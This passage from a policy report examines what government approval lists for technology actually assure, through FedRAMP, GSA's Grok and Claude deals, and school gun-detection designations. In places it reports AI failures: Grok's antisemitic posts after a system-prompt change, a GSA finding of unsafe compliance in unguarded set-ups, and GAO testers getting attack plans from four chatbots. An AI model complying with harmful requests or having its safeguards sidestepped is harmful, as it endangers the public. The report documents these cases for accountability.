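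Bergin also argued that FedRAMP should have accepted the outside assessors' findings, since it had approved those firms itself. But a former reviewer told ProPublica that the two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence if they were unwilling to put them in a report their client would see.

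Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the diagrams FedRAMP required. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which the firm disagreed with. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. GSA says professional auditors have no inherent conflict of interest when the provider pays them, and that assessors should record problems as formal findings.

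If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP heard doubts that an agency reading the formal assessment would not have seen. Under the law, that agency would still have had to presume the assessment adequate.

In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain its government cloud systems, including GCC High. The department barred people who were not US citizens from such work unless it had granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers, so even a careful reader of the plan would not have learned about them. The company says it had told officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

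Most of this evidence shows that reviewers couldn't verify GCC High's security, not that the product was insecure. It is also a single case, which journalists chose because the process had gone badly, so it can't show how often FedRAMP approves a service with so many questions unanswered. It does show that an approval can mean something quite different from what the published process implies.

### Who decides whether a service is secure enough

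The government has described FedRAMP's job in two incompatible ways. In July 2024 the White House issued a memorandum that, by FedRAMP's account, entirely replaced the old programme. According to ProPublica, the memorandum called for an "expert program" that could check what cloud providers say about their own security. In 2026 GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

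Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memorandum, objects that the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong. Still, GSA's position has a sound argument behind it, since agencies know what they will store in a service and how much harm a leak would do, and FedRAMP can't accept that risk for them.

Either FedRAMP or the agencies could judge whether a product is secure, given enough staff. FedRAMP would need experts, but by the time of ProPublica's report it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while issuing record numbers of authorisations. Former staff described it as little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says reforms have strengthened its oversight. Agencies would need people with the time and skill to read the authorisation packages, and ProPublica reports that they often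 don't have them.

The worst outcome is for FedRAMP and the agencies to understand approval differently. FedRAMP could approve a package because it contains enough information to judge the service, while an agency assumes somebody has already judged it. Nobody would then have decided that the service was secure enough. Pentagon officials made roughly the same assumption as the agency in this example, though at a time when FedRAMP and DISA were reviewing the risks more directly than GSA now describes.

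### "Certification" and the new Marketplace

FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, which explains rules that took effect on 4 July, says that "far too many people" inside and outside government mistakenly thought a FedRAMP authorisation was a "blanket risk acceptance" for all federal agencies. FedRAMP gives no survey or count to support this, so its statement doesn't show how common the mistake was. But the programme's staff deal with agencies and providers every day, and the Pentagon's audit is consistent with the statement.

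In May 2026, FedRAMP renamed every "FedRAMP Authorization" on the Marketplace a "FedRAMP Certification" because the old name was easy to confuse with an agency's own authorization to operate. The new name also has a legal basis, since the law defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a product has completed the FedRAMP process.

Nobody appears to have tested whether officials understand "certified" better than "authorised", so any view of the new word's effect is an inference. It should help with the confusion that FedRAMP describes. Officials who see that a service is "authorised" may reasonably think they already have permission to use it, while "certified" leaves room for a further decision. The change would probably have done little for the five Pentagon officials, because they knew they had to authorise their own systems and did so without reading all the documents.

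The new word doesn't fit the ISO definition of certification, because the government is reviewing services for its own use. It could also lead buyers to think that FedRAMP has checked more than security. Researchers could test how the wording affects officials by showing them the same Marketplace page with either the old word or the new one, then asking who had accepted the risk and whether anyone had tested the product's accuracy.

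FedRAMP also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes A to D. It did so because the old levels describe the damage a failure could do to an agency's own system, which the agency has to assess for itself. Using different labels for providers should discourage agencies from copying a provider's level without thinking. The letters may confuse people who are used to school grades, though, because Class A is the least demanding and Class D the most.

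In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed names that would have shown buyers how a service had been assessed. A service would be "Certified" if it had passed an assessment at one point in time and "Validated" if it could keep showing that it met the requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026). The final rules instead call both certifications. FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under the older process in June 2027, but existing approvals of that kind will last until at least the end of 2028, so buyers will still have to tell the two apart.

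Other changes leave more decisions to agencies, so an agency that doesn't read the package will miss more than it did before. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal data are sensitive enough to need government-standard encryption. Instead, providers must document where they use it, so that each agency can judge whether that suits its plans. FedRAMP has also abolished the list of weaknesses with planned repair dates, one of the documents that the Pentagon's officials should have read. It says that providers mostly used these lists to accept weaknesses for long periods, and it now requires a list of "Accepted Weaknesses". The franker name ought to prompt an agency to consider whether it accepts them too.

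The Marketplace changes may help more than the new name because they put some of the information where buyers already look. In July, FedRAMP (2026) added a public history of each product's certification, a clear sign when a provider is under a corrective action plan, and a status for products that are certified but "In Remediation". An agency can now see that something has gone wrong without opening the package. Hospitals using the NHS registry of AI scribes had no such record when a supplier disappeared from it. If FedRAMP had marked GCC High's conditions publicly in this way, officials who never saw the cover report might have learned of them.

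In October FedRAMP began labelling products that had qualified only under the pilot of its faster 20x process. In November it added a list of the outside services each product depends on, showing which ones FedRAMP has certified. The list could help an agency buying an AI product that relies on another company's cloud.

FedRAMP also stopped publishing figures on how many agencies had reused each approval. It gave no reason in its change log. Removing the figures could reduce herding, but they also showed cautious buyers roughly how many other agencies they could ask about their experience.

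## Two AI case reports: federal chatbots and school gun detection

Two American AI products have enough of a public record to compare with the three claims about approval lists. One is Grok, a chatbot that any federal agency can buy for 42 cents. The other is software from the company ZeroEyes that scans school security camera footage for guns. Several states wrote grant rules that, for a while, apparently only ZeroEyes could meet.

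### Grok on the federal purchasing programme

In the summer of 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched a government version of its chatbot Grok and announced that it was on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes a service agreement on the website of xAI's reseller, Carahsoft, with a file containing the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The agreement covered legal matters such as liability and data processing, so the words probably meant GSA had accepted xAI's terms. An official who found the file could easily have thought GSA had approved the chatbot itself.

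About two weeks after that date, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". GSA had been expected to offer Grok to every agency at a nominal price, as it did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots. In August, Wired reported that the deal had fallen through, and two of its sources believed the posts were the reason. The reference to xAI's federal contract also disappeared from Carahsoft's website.

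GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence from its offerings was not "a final determination". It also described its mission as ensuring that every AI tool the government deploys "meets the highest standards of security, reliability, and trustworthiness". Taken literally, this is a promise that the tools meet those standards, which goes well beyond permission to buy them.

GSA later tested the product. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said that the agency approved "families" of models if they passed its evaluations, and that a safety board would consider the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, GSA's safety team checked both models for systemic bias and tried to reproduce the reported problems and find their cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety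 team's guidelines.

In late September 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. The deal included an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP-aligned subscriptions, which implies that the 42-cent version hadn't yet been through FedRAMP's security review.

The safety tests suggest that GSA considered more than price and paperwork. But GSA did not explain what its guidelines required or how Grok had scored, which would have made the tests more useful to buyers, and the official who described them to FedScoop gave no figures. GSA's announcement covered the price, the length of the deal and the engineers xAI would provide, but did not mention safety testing, so agencies that read only the announcement knew less about Grok's safety than GSA did.

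An instruction added to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user types anything, apparently caused the July posts. It told Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims and was later removed. A model can therefore behave well with one set of instructions and badly with another, so GSA's result is evidence only about the set-up its team tested. Changing the instructions is also faster than the changes Facchini measured, because the model itself can stay the same.

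### A chatbot that GSA sold but did not host

In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's acquisition service, said USAi would help people find solutions "prior to making procurement decisions". A month later, the Grok deal let agencies buy Grok for 42 cents. At that time USAi had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta but not Grok, so agencies couldn't try Grok there before buying it.

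The main reason was safety, according to people interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). By February 2026, a GSA team that studies AI had sent senior officials a report on Grok. The team wrote that the chatbot's failures were not limited to unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Without extra protections, Grok tended to go along with harmful requests.

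In the weeks before the Journal's story, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi. The site then showed the logo but offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. A visitor who glanced at the page would probably have assumed that Grok had passed whatever review the other models had.

The report may be consistent with GSA's decision of September 2025, since Grok 4 could have met the guidelines with protections in place and failed without them. GSA may also have had a reason to be stricter about USAi than about sales. The platform gives employees at many agencies access to a model at once, while each buyer has to authorise its own system and can add its own filters. But a buyer has to know that the filters are needed, and GSA's finding about unguarded configurations was in an internal report.

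Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA evaluates models "through a comprehensive internal review process", had followed its established procedures with Grok, and would keep it "on schedule", presumably meaning the Multiple Award Schedule. His statement answers the charge that GSA skipped its own process, but leaves open whether the team's findings were right and what result would have led GSA to remove the product.

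### The Pentagon and the critics

The Pentagon also had internal warnings about Grok. In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out a classified review of several language models. People familiar with it told the Journal that Grok had security problems that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. During the Biden administration the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because xAI hadn't done enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own system.

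In July 2025 the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside contracts for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would run on unclassified and classified networks, and in February the Pentagon and xAI reportedly agreed on its use in classified systems. Unlike Anthropic, xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Agreeing to this made xAI a more convenient supplier, but it doesn't show that Grok is reliable.

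Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned that month. People familiar with the matter said this was partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth asking whether the Pentagon had tested and evaluated Grok "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". Her question shows only that a senator couldn't tell from outside whether it had. Some officials thought Grok was good at playing the enemy in war games.

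J. B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has made the fullest case against federal use of Grok. His *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* argued that the government's own rules don't allow agencies to treat approval as permanent, so new evidence of serious harm should prompt a review. As evidence, he cited the large numbers of sexualised images of women and apparent children that Grok had generated around the start of 2026. Branch also argued that federal use gives a product legitimacy beyond the agencies that bought it, though he had no survey or experiment showing that people see it that way.

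The images are indirect evidence about the product that agencies were buying, because they came from Grok's public tools, while GSA's agreement named two reasoning models. Branch replied that if users can easily get Grok to produce such images, its developer has too little control over it. GSA's internal report is more direct evidence about the federal product.

Branch also anticipated the objection that every language model has flaws. The objection has some merit. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that GAO staff posing as ordinary users in spring 2026 got usable attack plans from all four chatbots.

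### How far the Grok case supports the three claims

The Grok case gives mixed support to the claim that approval lists involve little safety checking. GSA ran tests that the Schedule's general rules don't require, but an unfavourable report from its own staff did not change the product's status. In late November 2026, Grok was still for sale at 42 cents on *Buy SI*, GSA's page for AI purchases.

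The record shows officials encouraging readers to infer that a listed product is safe, but it doesn't show any readers doing so. On the same purchasing page, GSA advises agencies to try products in a sandbox or a pilot before buying on a large scale, which suggests that GSA doesn't regard a listing as sufficient.

The closest thing to evidence that buyers then check less comes from the Energy Department. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, pointed out that the department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, was piloting Grok to answer questions and draft documents. The department's inventory of AI uses recorded pre-deployment testing as still "in-progress". A pilot can itself be a form of testing, though, and Branch had no evidence that the laboratory started early because GSA had listed Grok. The low price and political pressure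 to adopt AI would explain it equally well.

The Journal's sources said that the NSA's review deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, even though xAI had a contract. The assessment worked as it should, because officials there knew what the reviewers had found and acted on it.

### Claude's removal and return

GSA removed Claude from the Schedule and USAi in February 2026, on the same day that the Journal published its story about Grok. For several weeks, GSA's main contract was open to Grok, which GSA's own team had criticised, but not to Claude, which had done better in the NSA's review.

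The cause was a disagreement about how the military could use Claude. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government, then issued the directive that GSA cited. When GSA announced the removal, its administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency was joining the president in "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security" and did not mention any fault in Claude.

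Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is at least a judgement about security. Two courts have disagreed about it. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in northern California, ruled that the measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against a critic. In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier, so neither helps an agency estimate how often Claude's answers are wrong.

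The government had a separate concern about the safety of particular Anthropic models, which it addressed through export law. In June 2026 it put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared that people could get around their security restrictions. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after it and Anthropic had agreed on new safeguards.

On 27 October, with Claude back on the Schedule, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies a 40% discount with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Civilian agencies could therefore get a discount on the same Claude models that the Pentagon excluded.

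The removal doesn't seem to have put civilian buyers off for long. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that use by civilian federal agencies grew roughly twentyfold in a year. Newer models and low prices could explain much of that growth, but it still suggests that most of these agencies didn't take the removal as a warning about the product.

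### What DHS approves under the SAFETY Act

The school gun detection case involves the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 to encourage companies to develop anti-terrorism products. A company whose product fails during an attack could face enormous claims, so the Act limits the liability of approved sellers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the scheme and gives approval at three levels.

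The lowest level is Developmental Testing and Evaluation Designation, which is for products still being tested. DHS's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* explains that it protects sellers while they collect "additional efficacy data necessary for a full Designation". The protection is more limited than at the next level and normally lasts no more than 36 months.

Full Designation requires that further evidence and gives broader protection. Certification, the highest level, is open only to products that already have Designation, and it comes closest to assurance. According to DHS's *Certifications*, the product must perform as intended, match the seller's specifications and be "safe for use as intended". A certified product goes on an Approved Products List for Homeland Security, and its seller gains an additional legal defence against claims arising from terrorism.

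DHS also has a mark for each level, which sellers can use in their advertising. According to DHS's *SAFETY Act Marks*, the mark is green for the developmental level, blue for Designation and red for Certification. Green goes to the products with the least evidence behind them, though someone who didn't know the scheme might well guess that it was the best of the three.

The names cause a similar problem. When Rank One Computing received the developmental award for ROC Watch, a system that looks for faces and guns in security video, the company told customers that the award identified ROC Watch as a "qualified anti-terrorism technology undergoing continued testing and evaluation" (ROC, 2026). That description is fair, but a state law that requires only "qualified anti-terrorism technology" does not mention the continued testing.

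### How one company became the only one eligible

ZeroEyes' software scans video from a customer's existing cameras for visible guns. When it detects a possible gun, it sends an image to an operations centre, where former police officers and military veterans decide whether to alert the school and local authorities.

Lieb and Hanna (2024), in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, reported on the laws that paid for such systems. In May 2024 a Kansas budget bill offering schools up to $5 million was awaiting the governor's decision. To qualify, the software had to:

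- have a patent
- be "designated as qualified anti-terrorism technology"
- comply with certain security industry standards
- already be in use in at least 30 states
- recognise three broad classes of firearm, with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 permutations.

Only ZeroEyes met every condition, and the company had recommended those conditions to the lawmakers. The representative who proposed the funding had first wanted to name ZeroEyes in the bill. The final version left the name out but kept conditions that had the same effect.

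ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only firm that qualified under laws passed in Michigan and Utah in 2023 and bills passed in Florida and Iowa in 2024. Missouri's legislature then approved $2.5 million in matching grants for schools that bought designated software. Omnilert, a competitor whose system was in hundreds of schools, had applied for a patent and a designation but had received neither.

When reporters asked about these conditions, Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said the company wasn't paying legislators to write it into their bills. He suggested that the legislators were "making sure they're getting a vetted technology".

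At the time, ZeroEyes held only the developmental award. According to ZeroEyes (2022), DHS granted it in May 2022 after considering the company's plans for testing and deployment and customers' testimonials about the product's performance. Mike Lahiff, the chief executive, said then that the software "meets the strict criteria established by the DHS" and, more accurately, that it had "shown promise". DHS had vetted the application, but the award meant that the company still had to collect evidence that its product worked. Under the conditions in the state laws, this step in a testing programme became a qualification for public money.

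ZeroEyes received full Designation in October 2024, after the state laws of 2023 and the bills of early 2024. In Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act designation*, Lahiff said the company had to show DHS "several years of pressure testing". The Designation gave the company's claim to be vetted better support, though the public announcement did not include an error rate.

By 2026, ZeroEyes had a web page, *Certifications & Designations*, headed "Trusted & Tested". On it, the company describes its credentials as "documented assurance" and its SAFETY Act status as recognition of "an effective anti-terrorism solution". It accurately calls that status a Designation and does not claim Certification. The other credentials listed are for data security, cyber ratings and a connection to another company's emergency software. They may matter to a school's IT department, but they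 don't show how reliably the system distinguishes guns from other objects.

The company's competitors have since begun to qualify. Omnilert (2025) announced full Designation in March 2025, a few months before Iowa's 1 July deadline for designation. VOLT AI, which flags events in live video for people to review, received the developmental award at the end of July 2025, and ROC Watch received it a year later. A state that requires only a designation now has several companies to choose from, but the other conditions in the Kansas bill could still have excluded a newer company.

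| SAFETY Act level | What the award means | Video products and dates of award |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental Testing and Evaluation Designation | The company is still collecting evidence that the product works. | ZeroEyes (May 2022), VOLT AI (July 2025), ROC Watch (July 2026) |
| Designation | The company has given DHS the further evidence of effectiveness that it requires. | ZeroEyes (October 2024), Omnilert (March 2025) |
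| Certification | DHS is confident that the product will keep performing as intended and is safe for its intended use. | ZeroEyes does not claim it. |

### False alarms and missed guns

A school choosing a gun detection system needs to know how many guns it misses and how often it raises false alarms. *ZeroEyes marks successful 2025 highlighted by rapid growth* (2026) reports more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023, a figure that measures neither. It comes from the company, not an independent tester. If the count is right, the system has found many real guns, which is more than a demonstration can show.

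The company's count of 1,000 detections isn't enough to calculate either error rate. If 1,100 guns had appeared in clear view of the cameras in that time, the system would have missed 9% of them, and if 2,000 had appeared, it would have missed half. The count also doesn't show how many harmless objects the system wrongly reported to schools as guns.

Small error rates matter here because cameras run all day. As a hypothetical example, if the software wrongly flagged one object per camera each year, a district with 1,000 cameras would have almost three false alarms a day. If staff in the operations centre correctly dismissed 99% of them, about ten a year would still reach a school, and any of those could bring armed police. An independent test would therefore have to measure the software and the human reviewers together, using real school cameras. It also couldn't count guns hidden in bags,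 which the software isn't designed to find.

In January 2025 Omnilert's system failed to detect the gun that a student used to kill another student at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school district blamed the positions of the gunman and the cameras. In October 2025 the system flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, and armed police handcuffed him. DHS gave Omnilert full Designation between the two incidents. The incidents show that a designated system can fail in a real school, but two cases are too few to establish how often that happens or whether ZeroEyes's system performs better.

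### How far the gun-detection case supports the three claims

The claim that approval lists check little for safety fits the developmental award best, because DHS grants it to products whose effectiveness is still under study. It fits full Designation less well and Certification least, since DHS does assess how certified products perform. The state laws were flawed because "designated" covered both products still on trial and products that had finished their trials. During the Iowa debate, state representative Ross Wilburn objected that the federal designation was meant to encourage companies to develop technology, not to give one of them an advantage.

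There is less evidence that lawmakers thought a designation proved the software was safe and reliable. Alaimo suggested something close to this, but he was speaking for the company that benefited. Kristey Williams, who chaired the Kansas House committee on school budgets, defended the conditions by saying that ordinary bidding would take too long and that ZeroEyes' product was unique. After the company gave the committee a live demonstration, Adam Thomas, who had proposed the funding, said he hoped the system "does exactly what we saw it do". He seems to have relied more on the demonstration than on DHS.

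The record also doesn't show a school dropping a test because ZeroEyes was designated. There are still two reasons to expect less checking, even if everyone understands what the award means. The first is the liability protection. Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers* quotes Alaimo explaining that it covers the school as well as the company if a shooting is a terrorist incident. A school that can't lose a lawsuit over a missed gun has less reason to find out how often the system misses guns. The effect may be small, because the protection applies only to acts of terrorism and schools want to prevent shootings regardless of lawsuits.

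The grant conditions probably had more influence. Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety for a Maryland county and chairs a national council of school safety directors, praised the technology but doubted it was the priority for 95% of American schools. He pointed out that money set aside for it often leaves less for door locks, shatter-resistant windows and security staff. Where only one company qualified, a school could still test that company's product before accepting the grant. But if a competitor's system had done better in the same building, the school would have had to buy it without state money.

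## Ways to separate eligibility from assurance, and what supports each

The vague word "designated" caused much of the trouble with the state laws on gun detection. The easiest remedy is to choose words that describe only what a list's keepers did. "Eligible for purchase" implies less than "approved". The keepers can also state what they did not check, for example "We have not tested whether this tool's transcripts are accurate."

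The research on "breakthrough" drugs suggests that such statements can correct mistaken beliefs but may do little to change people's choices. FedRAMP's new wording is untested.

Governments also limit what vendors may claim. GSA's *Restriction on Advertising* (1999), a standard clause in contracts above a certain value, bars contractors from advertising a contract in a way that implies the federal government endorses or prefers the product, or considers it superior to others. According to GSA's *Other Improper Business Practices*, the clause is meant to prevent "the appearance of Government bias".

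GSA's policy also covers claims that the government "approves" a product, but the clause contractors sign omits that word, so a vendor could advertise its chatbot as "approved for federal purchase" and argue that it had kept to its contract. The Department of the Interior's *Restrictions on Endorsements* (1996) does include "approved", and it lets a contractor ask the contracting officer whether a particular advertisement is acceptable.

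Both clauses bind only the vendor. Some of the most flattering descriptions of listed AI products came from GSA and NHS England, so a similar rule for officials' press releases would probably do more good. Agencies have had these clauses since the 1990s, which suggests the clauses aren't burdensome but doesn't show that they change what readers believe. Better wording also can't help buyers who already know they lack assurance.

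### Separate lists for separate questions

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps two lists of medicines for different purposes. Its Essential Medicines List names the drugs that a health system should have available, which experts choose by weighing public need, benefit, safety and cost. The list gives each drug's generic name and form but is not an assessment of any manufacturer's product. The second list comes from a separate programme called prequalification, in which assessors examine a company's data on its version of a drug and inspect the factory. United Nations agencies use the results when they buy medicines.

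A company that makes bad tablets of an essential medicine can't point to the list of essential medicines as evidence of their quality. Governments could also keep separate registers for AI, one of vendors that councils may buy from and another of products that have passed a test.

The US military has long separated eligibility from assurance in its own purchasing. The responsibility check covers whether a company is solvent, honest and reliable, while a Qualified Products List names products, such as lubricants or electrical connectors, that have passed specified tests. Where the military requires qualification, a company must pass the responsibility check and offer a tested product to win the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, contracting officers must also tell those who maintain the list about problems that might justify removing a product, such as a failed inspection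 or a change in its design.

First-article testing is another check, done after the contract is signed. The contractor supplies an early unit, and the government or the contractor tests it before full production begins. This catches a company that can build one good prototype but can't set up a production line. The closest equivalent for an AI scribe would be to test it as the council has set it up, with the council's microphones and note templates, before all the social workers use it.

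The regulation doesn't usually require first-article tests of products normally sold on the commercial market. The assumption is that other customers have already found the faults. That works better for a connector that fails visibly than for an AI scribe whose errors make sense in context. Nearly all the AI on current approval lists is commercial.

Germany's laboratory comparison of rapid COVID-19 tests is the best evidence for separate product tests. But two registers could confuse people more than one would. A vendor on the first register will be tempted to describe itself as "on the government's AI register", and a buyer may not know there is another. Showing both eligibility and assurance in a single record would avoid this.

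### A listing for one version and one use

If the keepers of the West Yorkshire list had tested the officer's transcription tool, they could have published a record like the one below. The product and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | HomeNote 4.2, with the speech and language models in use on 3 September 2026 |
| Eligibility | Councils may buy it until 31 December 2027. We checked the company's accounts, prices and data protection. |
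| Use tested | Drafting notes of social workers' conversations in English, before anyone corrects them |
| Test | 200 role-played conversations with local accents, of which 120 were in quiet offices and 80 in homes with a television on or people talking over each other |
| Result in offices | 9 of 120 notes (7.5%) contained an error that changed the meaning. The limit is 10%. **Passed.** |
| Result in homes | 22 of 80 notes (27.5%) contained such an error. The limit is 10%. **Failed.** |
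| Not tested | Young children's speech, telephone calls, other languages, and how many errors social workers notice |
| Tester | A university laboratory that we chose and paid |
| Test result expires | 30 September 2027, or earlier if either model or the standard note template changes |
| Buyer's own test | Try 20 of your own recordings and file the results before use |
| Incidents and changes of status | None reported since listing |

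The officer can see that she may buy HomeNote and that it failed in the setting where she wants to use it. An ordinary list would have shown her only that she may buy it. A single average error rate would have misled her too, because 15.5% of all the notes had errors, but more than a quarter of those from homes did.

Even the pass is uncertain, because with 9 bad notes in 120, the true rate in offices could plausibly be as high as 14%. A cautious tester would use more recordings or allow fewer bad notes. Her own 20 recordings can reveal local problems but can't replace the main test, because even if all 20 notes were perfect, the true rate of bad notes could still be almost 14%.

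A hurried buyer might also stop reading a long record at "Councils may buy it", much as patients in Zhu and colleagues' experiment seemed satisfied with a line about approval. The list's keepers should therefore put the failed result next to the line on eligibility, and anyone who copies the listing into a catalogue should have to copy both.

The expiry date deals with changes to the model. Memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House's budget office, already gives a useful definition of the changes that matter. It describes a "significant modification" as one that alters an AI system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But nobody knows whether a change has done this until somebody tests the new version, and the vendor usually learns of the change first.

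A purchasing memorandum issued at the same time, M-25-22, suggests some contract terms that would help. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB director Russell Vought encouraged agencies to require vendors either to meet a performance standard before deploying a new version or to go back to the old one if the new one falls short. Vendors can go back only while the old model still exists, which may not be long.

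Frequent retesting could be expensive. A tester who used different recordings for each version would need about 435 per version to have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had raised the share of bad notes from 5% to 10%. Using the same recordings for both versions would take fewer, because neither version could get a harder set by chance. Software could do much of this overnight and send a person only the notes that had changed.

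Reusing recordings gives vendors a chance to train on them. M-25-22 tells agencies that the data for independent evaluations should not be accessible to the vendor, and M-25-21 warns them to check that vendors haven't trained on test data. But most AI scribes run on the vendor's servers or a cloud provider's, so the test recordings pass through computers that the vendor controls. The tester would have to replace some recordings each year and forbid the vendor from keeping any.

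Some vendors will reasonably object that if a listing lapses at every change, companies will lose it for improving their products or fixing security holes quickly. Under a fair rule, a vendor could release an urgent security fix at once, the record would be marked "changed since testing", and the tester would have a few weeks to test the new version.

### A test that the buyer has to record

A central test can't cover every office, so somebody has to check the tool where people will use it. M-25-22 requires US federal agencies to test the products that vendors propose "to the greatest extent practicable". The agencies' contracts must let them keep evaluating a product after they buy it, and vendors must give them the access and time they need. Similar rules would have helped the American cities that couldn't try a system until they had signed a contract.

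M-25-21 adds stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must:

- test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world
- write an assessment of its purpose, data, costs and likely effects
- have someone in the agency who didn't work on the system review that assessment
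- get a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

An agency still has to test an AI system when it can't see the vendor's code or data. It can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place for high-impact uses, and they must stop any such use that doesn't comply.

The independent reviewer's comments must reach the person who signs, which is a sensible response to unread documents at the Pentagon. But that person can still sign an assessment without reading it. A count of errors in 20 transcripts is harder to produce without running the tool, so the record should include results as well as the signer's name.

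An agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots from the rules, and can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it.

The definition of high-impact AI is probably a bigger gap. OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision. But according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI used to support applicant evaluation likely falls outside the high-impact category. Both positions can be correct, because a tool that supports a decision may not be its principal basis. In practice, a tired manager may just follow the tool's ranking.

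A scribe could escape the high-impact classification in the same way. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes translation that directly informs an agency's decision, but it doesn't mention transcription. If a federal agency used HomeNote, it could argue that a caseworker made the decision and the tool only wrote the note, even if the next caseworker read only the note.

FAS, an American science policy group, argues that M-25-21's flexibility makes it harder to implement consistently, because each agency has to build its own oversight system. This will be hardest for agencies without technical staff.

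OMB's next memorandum on the subject, M-26-04 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*), relies more on paperwork. It tells agencies to make sure that the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. Asking for the results of tests for bias, honesty and accuracy is optional.

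A vendor can therefore meet the minimum without giving the agency any test of its own choosing. The memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but agencies have been applying it. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers instructions in May, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported similar guidance from the Pentagon in October.

M-25-22 also gives agencies the right to share vendors' test results, but only internally. It doesn't address sharing them with other agencies or the public. A buyer elsewhere can therefore learn that an agency bought a product without learning how well it performed. Requiring agencies to publish results, or at least share them with other public buyers, would make each local test much more valuable.

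### Who pays the assessor, and what a false claim costs

A vendor that chooses its assessor can choose a lenient one. The British insulation schemes and FedRAMP's review of GCC High both suggest a conflict of interest, but only an experiment can show how much it matters.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

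This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI system's safety. Still, a government running an AI list could adopt all the changes by charging every vendor the same fee, assigning the laboratories itself and repeating a sample of their tests.

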